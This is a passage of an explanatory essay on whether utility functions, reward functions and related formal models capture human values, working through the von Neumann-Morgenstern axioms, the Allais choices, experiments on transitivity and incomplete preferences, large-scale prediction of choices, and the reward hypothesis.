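# How well simple models of human values capture what people value

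## What a model of human values is and how it can be tested

A model of human values is a compact description of what a person cares about, usually written so that someone can calculate with it. Economists use such models to predict purchases, and AI researchers use them to give machines goals that suit the people they serve. It can be hard to tell what a person values, because what they enjoy, want and do can conflict with what they approve of. Bob, for example, is on a diet. He enjoys sugar and is tempted by it when biscuits are within reach, but he disapproves of eating it. Some evenings he eats the biscuits anyway.

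Bob's behaviour on those evenings suggests that he values sugar, but if asked, he would say he values his diet. Both are evidence, so anyone programming an assistant to buy the groceries Bob values has to decide how to use each and define what "values" means.

Researchers often don't say what they mean by values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The 87% figure partly reflects how the papers were chosen. The search began from four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, and that method involves utility maximisation, as the reviewers point out. They also classed 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but this figure is unreliable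 because their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time.

The definitions that researchers do offer conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, surveyed what 22 authors had written on the subject up to early 2019 and found several theories that were internally consistent but hard to reconcile with one another. Some of these authors locate values in behaviour, such as choosing or approving, while others hold that values exist in the brain whether or not behaviour shows them.

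### The basic terms

A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another. For example, Bob may prefer apples to pears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a mental evaluation. Observers can learn about it from what the person says or infer it from what the person chooses.

Inferring preferences from choices can go wrong even when the person choosing isn't conflicted. In the encyclopedia's example, a host offers a dinner guest, Erna, the last apple in the basket or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Anyone who reads her choices as preferences must conclude that she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple, and also the reverse. Counting "taking the last piece of fruit" as a separate option removes the contradiction, but an observer needs to know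 something about Erna's reasons to think of that. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the theory that equates preferences with choices "completely untenable".

Hausman also holds that preferences in economics are total, meaning they take everything relevant into account. A partial preference concerns only one aspect. Bob prefers the biscuit for taste and the apple for health. It is unclear whether he has a settled total preference, or whether he would give one ranking at breakfast and act on a different one at nine in the evening.

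A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose a woman likes a concert best, a film second and an evening at home least, and the concert is assigned a utility of 1 and home 0. If she likes the film exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of home, the film's utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Economists once explained preferences by quantities of pleasure, but in the modern construction theorists start with the person's ranking and choose numbers to match it, so the 0.7 is not an amount of pleasure.

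The other terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as "at the gate, in dry weather". A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as walking on at the gate and climbing on the slope. A reward function assigns a number to each event or step. The sum of those numbers over some stretch of time is the return, and the modeller treats the agent as maximising it. Modellers often discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state onward under its policy.

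Reward and value are easy to confuse, but a hike in three stages shows the difference between them. A hiker walks from a gate to a slope without pain, climbs to a ridge with some pain, and then steps onto a summit she loves.

| State | Reward for the next step | Value without discounting | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Slope | −2 | 8 | 7 |
| Ridge | +10 | 10 | 10 |

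The last column is easiest to read from the bottom. The ridge has a value of 10 because only the summit's reward remains. The slope's value is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and the gate's is 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The slope has the worst reward on the route but still has a high value because it leads to the summit. If the hiker instead adopts a policy of turning back at the slope, which brings no reward, the values of the gate and the slope drop to zero, even though her reward function is unchanged. Values in this technical sense are forecasts of reward that an agent has to learn and can get wrong.

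### Three accounts of what values are

Neither "reward function" nor "value function" means the same as "values" in ordinary speech, and theorists disagree about which comes closer. Can Eren Sezener proposed in 2015 that a person's values are their reward function, which a machine could infer from their actions. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, compares this proposal with his own, which starts from the value function and defines human values as concepts that have become linked to reward and that people then value for their own sake. A 2018 post by Nandi Schoots, Sabrina Kavanagh and Erin Linebarger, which Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, instead splits preferences into liking, wanting and approving. Liking is the pleasure someone feels when experiencing a thing. Wanting is the motivational pull toward it, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word.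 Approving is judging on reflection that the thing fits one's goals or self-image. Bob likes and wants sugar but does not approve of eating it. The split describes his conflict but does not settle which of the three should guide the person who buys his groceries.

### Predicting people and representing what they care about

A model has descriptive adequacy if it predicts what a person does. It has normative adequacy if it represents what should count as good by that person's own lights. An experiment with small children, which Sotala cites, pulls the two apart. In the "Less Is More" task a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will receive the treats from the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five treats all the same, and so get two. A model on which these children prefer fewer treats would predict their pointing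 well. As an account of what they care about it is absurd. (Sotala concedes that the experimenters did not report how the children took their repeated failure, but it is hard to imagine that they were pleased.)

A person can also agree with a model that predicts his behavior poorly. Bob, for example, might fully agree with a model on which he cares only about his health, even though it wrongly predicts what he does on many evenings.

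People can disagree about what "by that person's own lights" means. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a demanding interpretation, in which values are only those criteria of choice that are part of living well. On this view, anyone collecting a person's values should leave out merely instrumental criteria, such as "acquiring wealth." Choices alone will rarely show whether a criterion is merely instrumental. For example, a woman who saves for the sake of being rich and a woman who saves for her children's schooling may make identical deposits for twenty years.

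### Sotala's eight criteria

Sotala gives the fullest checklist for models of this kind. It covers one person's values, and Sotala leaves the problem of combining many people's values for later. The first four criteria concern whether a model is correct, and the other four concern whether it would help someone build a machine that learns human values.

1. Psychological realism: the model fits what researchers know about people and, at a minimum, predicts what most typical experimental subjects do.
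2. Individual variation: it can represent people as different as Western and non-Western, or autistic and non-autistic.
3. Testability: it makes predictions specific enough to fail.
4. Integration with existing theories: it agrees with what neighbouring fields, such as neuroscience and moral psychology, have established.
5. Range of values: it has room for abstract and idiosyncratic values, for example a wish to act free from manipulation.
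6. Internal conflict: it can represent someone who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it.
7. Change: it allows values to develop, and helps to predict what people will later regret.
8. Generalisation: it extends existing values to circumstances that nobody had in mind when the values formed.

A legal example motivates the demand that a model of human values generalise. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After aircraft arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that choice, since otherwise every transcontinental flight would have exposed its operator to countless trespass suits. Someone who knew only that landowners prefer unlimited ownership upward could not work out this solution. They would also need to know why people cared about owning land, and to notice that an aeroplane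 passing far overhead takes away little of what they valued.

In an early version of his checklist, *Desiderata for a Model of Human Values*, Sotala (2015) put usefulness for AI safety first and asked for a "functional" model, one that explains how values drive behaviour in enough detail for a simulation. That version did not include individual variation or the range of values.

Sotala judged Sezener's account and his own against the final list, without numerical scores, and found both too vague to make novel predictions. Sezener's account allows the reward function to be any computer program, so it can accommodate any individual and any value that a program can express, but this also makes it untestable. The more a model can accommodate, the harder it is to test, and a model could meet most of the criteria on the list without providing any information about a particular person.

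### Four tests

The eight criteria, together with one question that they leave implicit, condense into four tests.

*Prediction.* Does the model predict new choices, ones that played no part in fitting it? Psychological realism, individual variation and testability all come down to this. For Bob, the modeller should be able to say in advance on which evenings he will eat the biscuits. (Integration with other theories gives a reason to expect success here, and needs no test of its own.)

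Sotala's list leaves implicit the question of identification, which is whether any amount of data can single out one version of the model. Bob's evenings fit a man who cares about sugar and acts on it, but they fit equally well a man who cares about his diet and has a weak will. Observing more evenings of the same sort would not show which man he is. Stuart Armstrong, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger review, proved more generally that without assumptions that go beyond the data, observers can deduce nothing about a person's reward function from behaviour.

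*Extension* is whether the model carries over to new situations. It covers generalisation, change and much of what Sotala meant by range. Suppose a shop starts selling a harmless, calorie-free sweetener. Bob should welcome it if he objects to sugar because of his weight, but he may not if his diet is an exercise in self-control. A model that contains only his past verdicts on biscuits can't predict how he will react.

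A model passes the *endorsement* test if the person, on seeing what it implies, would accept it as a fair account of what they care about. The "fewer treats" model of the three-year-olds fails this test, and a model of Bob that contains only sugar presumably does too. A person with conflicting values will also not recognise themselves in a model that leaves out one side of the conflict. Endorsement is fallible evidence, though. Turchin and Denkenberger remark that people may dislike having others extract their values and may deny a correct description, and that hardly anyone has a complete picture of their own values to compare it with. People could just as easily accept a wrong description because it flatters them.

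### What "simple" means

Calling a model simple because its formula is short, or successful because it fits the data, is misleading. Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit should not by itself raise anyone's confidence in a theory with free parameters, which are numbers that a researcher adjusts to match the data. The reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and whether they were plausible to begin with.

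Utility functions are an extreme case if an "outcome" means an entire history of the world. Whatever Bob does this year, some utility function ranks the resulting history above every other, so he has maximised that function perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point, citing Rohin Shah. The formula is very short, but it would have fitted Bob just as well if he had eaten nothing but biscuits or thrown them all away, so it doesn't explain his lapses or his restraint.

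A utility model rules out some preferences if outcomes are defined more narrowly. For example, if the outcomes are just three stamps, no utility function can represent a collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A would need a higher utility than itself. How much the model rules out therefore depends on what its user counts as an outcome, which the formula does not specify.

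Economists have measures of both how well a model predicts choices and how much behaviour it rules out. Completeness, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines it, is the share of the possible reduction in prediction error that a model achieves. Suppose a crude baseline mispredicts 40 choices in 100, the best possible rule with the same information mispredicts 10, and the model mispredicts 16. Its completeness is (40 − 16) / (40 − 10) = 0.8. Restrictiveness measures how much the model rules out. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generate random hypothetical data sets that satisfy only modest conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and check how closely the model can fit them. A model that fits nearly all of them has low restrictiveness, which makes its success with real people less impressive. According to *Using Machine Learning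 to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), an extra free parameter raises completeness and lowers restrictiveness, so a modeller has to weigh the gain against the loss.

Counting parameters is no substitute for this measurement. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites results for variants of two economic theories in which restrictiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.92 and differed widely even between variants with the same number of parameters. A simple model of values is therefore one that has a short description and rules out most of what people might conceivably have done. Passing the prediction test is informative when a model is simple in this sense, but such simplicity is no evidence that people would endorse the model. For example, "prefers fewer treats" is short and excludes a great deal, and it often correctly predicts where a three-year-old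 will point.

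## One utility function for all of a person's choices

If a woman likes a film exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of a concert and a 30% chance of an evening at home, she can give the film a utility of 0.7. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions, called axioms, under which such numbers exist for everything she might choose. The notation L ≽ M means that she likes gamble L at least as much as gamble M, L ≻ M that she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that she is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a gamble that gives her L with probability p and otherwise N. The version that Demski and most textbooks use has four axioms.

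- Completeness: for any two gambles, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. She can always rank them or call them equal.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above zero. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides doesn't change the ranking.

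The theorem states that if her preferences meet all four, she ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function u. EconPort writes the expected utility of a gamble g with outcomes a₁ to aₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ as u(g) = p₁u(a₁) + … + pₙu(aₙ).

By continuity, some chance of the concert, with staying home otherwise, is as good to the woman as the film. That chance is 70%, so the film has a utility of 0.7. Suppose she is then offered a gamble with a 50% chance of the film and a 50% chance of staying home. By independence, replacing the film with that 70% chance of the concert doesn't change how much she likes the gamble. The gamble then gives her a 35% chance of the concert, so its utility is 0.35. Any gamble can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and she prefers whichever gamble gives her the larger chance.

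The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 3 leaves all her rankings of gambles unchanged, so calling the concert "twice as good" as something else is meaningless. For the same reason, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether she enjoys the concert more than her neighbour does.

An observer can describe all her preferences with a utility function if they satisfy the four axioms, but not if they break even one. This holds whether she formed her preferences through calculation, habit or her mother's advice, so the theorem also doesn't show that she has a utility function in her head.

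Continuity gets the least attention of the four axioms. It fails for anyone who holds that one value trumps another, which James Griffin defines as any amount of the first being worth more than any amount of the second. Suppose a judge holds that honour trumps money. She prefers honour with $100 to honour with nothing, and prefers either to disgrace with $1 million. She then ranks honour with nothing above any gamble with even a tiny chance of disgrace, so no probability p makes a gamble between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good to her as the middle one. People talk about life and honour this way, but most will drive across town to save a few dollars, which slightly raises their chance of dying.

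### Independence and the Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. It can be described as a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. The table shows the prize for each ticket under four options.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
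| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same while $5 million is much more than $1 million. No utility function fits both answers. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Choosing A over B requires

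u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5). Choosing D over C requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), which is the exact opposite. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much the person likes money or how cautious they are. It arises because A and B agree on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, and independence requires people to ignore whatever two options share.

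In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller, hypothetical sums. Of these people, 82% took the certain prize in the first choice, 83% took the riskier gamble in the second, and 61% made both of these conflicting choices.

Kahneman and Tversky's model, prospect theory, is consistent with these answers. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses more weight than equal gains, and replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). If v is the subjective value of money and nothing has a value of zero, choosing A over B requires v(1) > w(0.89)v(1) + w(0.10)v(5), and choosing D over C requires w(0.10)v(5) > w(0.11)v(1). Some value of v(5) satisfies both inequalities as long as 1 − w(0.89) is larger than w(0.11). For example, if a person treats 89% as if it were 75%, and 11% as if it were 18%, then 1 − w(0.89)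 is 0.25 and w(0.11) is 0.18. This person chooses as if they valued certainty for itself.

### Transitivity and noise

No utility function can represent preferences that run in a cycle, like those of the stamp collector. Psychologists have reported such cycles since Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). But people also give different answers to the same question at different times, and this ordinary inconsistency is hard to tell apart from a real cycle.

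Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the problem with a student who lets his adviser pick where on campus they meet. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is transitive on each day, but her majority choices across the three days form a cycle.

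The usual test takes the majority choice in each pair and looks for cycles, so it would wrongly classify the adviser's preferences as intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues use a different test. Let P(x,y) be the share of occasions on which someone chooses x over y. If their ranking is transitive at every moment, then whenever they rank x above y and y above z, they also rank x above z, so P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) can't exceed 1. The adviser passes because her total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser picks the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third only 70% of the time. He fails with a total of 1.1, even though his majority choices contain no cycle.

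Tversky had screened 18 volunteers for a tendency toward cycles and kept eight, who chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. In the reanalysis, six of the eight had choice frequencies outside the permitted range, but only one was so far outside that chance was an unlikely explanation. Of 107 other data sets, which pooled choices across people, four showed significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran Tversky's experiment on 18 people without screening them, using three sets of gambles. One person violated the condition significantly, in two of the sets. The test can detect violations, since it rejected about 77% of the data sets they simulated from non-transitive alternatives.

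This result preserves transitivity, but it lets a person's ranking change from one moment to the next. The adviser has a stable utility function over combinations of place and weekday, but not over places alone. When someone's rankings shift for no reason an observer can find, the data support a collection of utility functions but don't show which one represents what the person cares about.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, think that some cycles reflect real preferences rather than mistakes. They use the finding that people decide more slowly, and make more mistakes, when they value two options almost equally. Mistakes should therefore tend to be slow. They infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person chose x more often than y in the decisions made within that limit. They applied this rule to two older experiments,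 with 60 and 30 participants. Where the rule revealed a preference at every step of a possible cycle, the preferences were non-transitive an average of 19% of the time in the first experiment and 14% in the second.

One participant in the second experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. This pattern is typical of the data. People accept a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds at each step of a series, but choose the larger prize when they compare the two ends of the series directly. However, each pair came up only 20 times, so 60% means 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference would have about a one in four chance of reaching 12 or more. The response times add evidence, but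 20 trials is also a small sample for estimating how a person's response times are distributed.

Cycles are easier to find when researchers design gambles to produce them. Take three gambles with equally likely prizes, where the same draw decides all three: X pays 15, 15 or 3, Y always pays 10, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. X beats Y in two draws out of three, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so anyone who picks the more frequent winner will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that cycles could be the most common pattern with gambles like these. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, gave 220 people similar problems four times each and used changes in their answers to estimate how often they made errors. After accounting for those errors, Birnbaum found that only about 3% of preference patterns were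 truly non-transitive.

*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity that count as real by Regenwetter's own standard, but far fewer when the display made it easy to assess each option as a whole. This fits the participant above, who may have compared prizes with prizes and odds with odds. Transitivity seems to be a good approximation for most people most of the time, and weakest when they compare options feature by feature.

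### Completeness and hard choices

Completeness has more serious problems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two things she prefers nor call them equally desirable.

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang calls his reasoning from such cases the small-improvement argument. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets it out roughly as follows.

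1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a somewhat higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the original two careers are not equally good either, and none of the three standard relations holds between them.

The conclusion follows because, if the two careers were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. The same argument works for a person's preferences, and decision theorists discussed that version in the 1950s, decades before Raz. If she has no preference between law and music and completeness holds, she must be indifferent, so an extra $500 a year in either career should make her prefer it.

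One reply is that one of the careers may be better for her, or they may be equal, but she doesn't know enough about them or about herself to tell. This challenges the first and third premises, because she has reason to say "I can't tell which is better" but not "neither is better." The reply is clearly right for some choices. She has never been a clarinettist, for example, and a year in an orchestra might settle the matter. The reply is less convincing when she knows both options well, as when two old friends ask to see her on the same evening. To defend completeness, it must also assume the disputed claim that she has a hidden ranking to discover.

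John Broome and others blame vagueness instead. Just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, it can be indeterminate which career is better, so the third premise is neither true nor false. Chang accepts the argument but denies that the careers are beyond comparison. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par." Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, she notes, and they work in such different fields that calling them equally creative seems wrong. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement in the series could make comparison with Mozart impossible.

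Broome uses vagueness and Chang uses parity to explain why neither career is clearly better, but neither explanation gives the person a single precise number for each career. A common substitute is a set of utility functions, where she prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives law 10, better-paid law 11 and music 8, while another gives them 8, 9 and 10. Both rank better-paid law above law, but the first ranks music below both law careers and the second ranks it above them. Robert Aumann developed a model of this kind in 1962 by dropping completeness and keeping versions of the other axioms.

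Incomplete preferences are hard to observe because most experiments make people choose. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) avoids this problem. Participants ranked gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, such as one that paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. The researchers used these rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then paid the person according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. This gave people a reason to state a preference when they had one and to admit it when they didn't.

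In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who said it at least once rose to 76%. Uncertainty about the odds doesn't seem to be the main cause. The share was 36% among people who were sure of their estimate of the odds and 43% among those who were unsure. Telling people the exact probability left the overall share unchanged. This counts against the reply that these people were merely unsure, if that means unsure about facts in the world, but they could still have been unsure of their own tastes.

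When the same participants had to choose, they violated transitivity much more often, and about a third of these violations involved gambles they had called equal or been unable to rank. Nearly everyone (95%) also chose at least once against a strict preference they had stated. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, which would make incompleteness almost universal. Carelessness could also cause reversals, but they were most common on questions that other participants had declined to answer.

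Some people randomise when faced with hard choices, which is difficult to interpret. Someone who strictly prefers a coin toss between two gambles to either gamble violates independence, which requires the toss's utility to lie between those of the two gambles. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) had 900 people choose a mixture of two gambles, such as 70% of the first and 30% of the second, and later had them divide the weight between that mixture and one of the original gambles. People who wanted the mixture for its own sake should have put all the weight on it the second time. People who chose 70% because they had a wavering preference for the first gamble should have leaned toward that gamble again. Among those who had really mixed the gambles, 75% to 80% of answers fitted a wavering preference and fewer than 15% fitted a taste for mixing.

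People could also skip a question and accept an undisclosed substitute, and they did so 10% to 15% of the time. Only skipping counted as a sign that they couldn't rank the gambles, so the experiment probably missed people who couldn't rank them but mixed them anyway. *Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment with contrary evidence. Choices that expected utility couldn't explain were usually incompatible with complete preferences of any general kind, and tended to come from people who randomised deliberately.

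### Predicting thousands of choices

A model that fails in special cases could still predict most choices. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested this on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They had a neural network find the utility function that best fitted the choices, rather than picking a formula in advance, and then tested it on about 1,000 pairs it had not seen. They did the same for prospect theory. For comparison, they also trained a network that received all the numbers in both gambles and could combine them in any way.

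| Model | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

A coin toss would score 50%. If the unconstrained network is close to the best possible rule, expected utility achieves about 90% of the possible improvement over a coin toss ((81.4 − 50) / (84.8 − 50)), and prospect theory about 93%. Expected utility's score is impressive for a model whose central axiom Allais refuted in 1953, but less so than it looks, because the models predict what most people chose, and disagreements between individuals partly cancel out in a majority. The expected utility model here also includes random error in choice, so its success doesn't show that anyone satisfies the axioms.

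Predictions improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on the gamble it was paired with. This is a problem for theories that assume people's values are fixed, as both expected utility and prospect theory do. The mixture of theories captures most of the improvement with parts that are easy to interpret. It has two utility curves, one of which gives losses more weight than gains, and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it blends them differently depending on the pair of gambles. It also predicted individual participants' choices somewhat better than prospect theory did. With only as much data as earlier experiments had, however, theories written by humans predicted better than the learned ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small data sets may have kept psychologists' theories simple.

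Larger models have since covered more kinds of choices. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and a neural network again predicted them better than the leading theories. In the same year, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They trained a language model further on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment. Critics doubt that Centaur reproduces human thinking. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people recall about seven.

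Accuracy of this kind has a further limit as evidence of what people value. The experimenters already knew that nearly all the participants in the gambling experiments wanted more money. The models learned how people handle risk and numbers, which may include mistakes. In Birnbaum's experiment, for example, some people who liked safe gambles chose a safe option even when the riskier one paid at least as much on every draw. A model that predicts this choice describes them better, but few of them would want a financial adviser to act on its predictions.

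### The axioms as standards

Defenders of expected utility often accept these failures and say that the axioms describe how a rational person would choose. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, gave the conflicting answers when he first saw Allais's problem. He then laid out the options by ticket number, as in the table above, decided that tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't matter, and changed his second answer. On this view, the common answers are a kind of illusion, and a model of what people care about should correct for it.

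Some people don't change their minds, and they can give a reason. Drawing ticket 1 after choosing B means leaving with nothing when a million was certain, which is worse than simply losing a lottery. If that outcome has its own utility, u(0*), lower than u(0), the contradiction disappears: the first answer requires 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0*) + 0.10u(5), the second requires 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), and both can be true. Distinguishing outcomes in this way also made sense of Erna, who declined the last apple out of politeness. Some people may well care about the difference between these outcomes. But if a theorist may add regret to the outcomes whenever independence fails, independence no longer rules out any choices.

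The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the collector, who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, will pay a dollar to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer gives her C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. She has her original stamp back and is three dollars poorer, and the dealer can start again. A real collector would notice and refuse the next trade, but she would have to act against one of her preferences to do so, which is a good reason to think that something is wrong with them.

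The money pump is a much weaker argument against incompleteness. The woman with no preference between music and either version of the legal career might give up the better-paid legal job for the musical one, and later give up the musical one for the original legal job. Each trade is consistent with her preferences, yet she ends up with something worse than she started with. Unlike the collector, she has no preference for making either trade. She can protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she left the better-paid job for music, she would then refuse the original legal job and lose nothing by her own standards.

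Once she follows this rule, she acts as if she ranked music above the original job, so a defender of completeness can reply that her choices look complete after all. But the ranking an observer would infer depends on which offer came first. If she had started in the original legal job, she could have moved to music and back without breaking the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on recent work by Elliott Thornley, Adam Bales and Sami Petersen to argue that rationality doesn't require expected utility maximisation, and that agents can avoid exploitation even if no utility function represents their preferences. This seems right, at least for incomplete preferences.

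Even someone who satisfies every axiom may have preferences they would reject on reflection, because the axioms restrict only how preferences relate to each other. If Bob consistently chose biscuits over his health in every gamble, he would have a well-defined utility function, but he might still wish he had a different one.

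## Reward functions and what behaviour reveals about them

A utility function over whole outcomes doesn't specify how much each moment contributes, whereas a reward function scores each step. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that pursuing any goal can be described as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. If he is right, someone could in principle write down everything Bob cares about as points for sweetness, health, kept promises and so on, though watching Bob might not be enough to work out those points.

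### An extra axiom about time

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They begin with preferences over histories, meaning sequences of events, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, each history has a utility, and the reward for an event could be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But the same event can then earn different rewards depending on everything that came before it, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

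Markov rewards require a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for an event t followed by a continuation A. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of gambles, but in terms of utilities it amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for any two continuations A and B. Here γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on the event but not on what follows it. An event can make the difference between two continuations smaller, but it has to shrink all such differences in the same proportion, and it can never reverse one. Given all five axioms, u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), so the utility of a history is the reward for its first event plus the discounted utility of the rest.

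Suppose a man would rather have dinner with his sister (utility 10) than read at home (utility 4), but would rather read if they have just quarrelled. No discount factor can account for this, because the quarrel makes the difference of 6 negative. Giving the quarrel its own reward doesn't help either, because the same amount is added to both evenings and dinner still has the higher total.

The four older axioms also cause problems. Bowling and colleagues respond that the evidence of human irrationality concerns behaviour, whereas their theorem concerns the goals that people pursue, well or badly. This is a fair reply for someone like Savage, who came to regard his own answers to Allais as a mistake, but it doesn't help with the woman who has no ranking between law and music, because her goals themselves are incomplete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone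 who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

Bowling and colleagues also show that a goal that includes a limit can break independence. For example, a nurse might want the best-paid rota that leaves her at least three free evenings a week on average. She prefers rota A, with $500 and three free evenings, to rota B, with $900 and two. But if she has to work rota C, with $100 and four free evenings, every other week, her preference reverses. Alternating B and C gives her an average of $500 and three free evenings, while alternating A and C gives her $300 and three and a half. Both meet her limit, so she prefers B and C because it pays more. Her rule seems sensible, but no single reward function represents it.

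### Taking turns and keeping promises

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward function can single out. Two states and two actions are enough to produce one. For example, a driver might take one road in the morning and another in the evening, and be able to keep to the left or the right on each. She wants to keep to the same side on both roads and doesn't care which.

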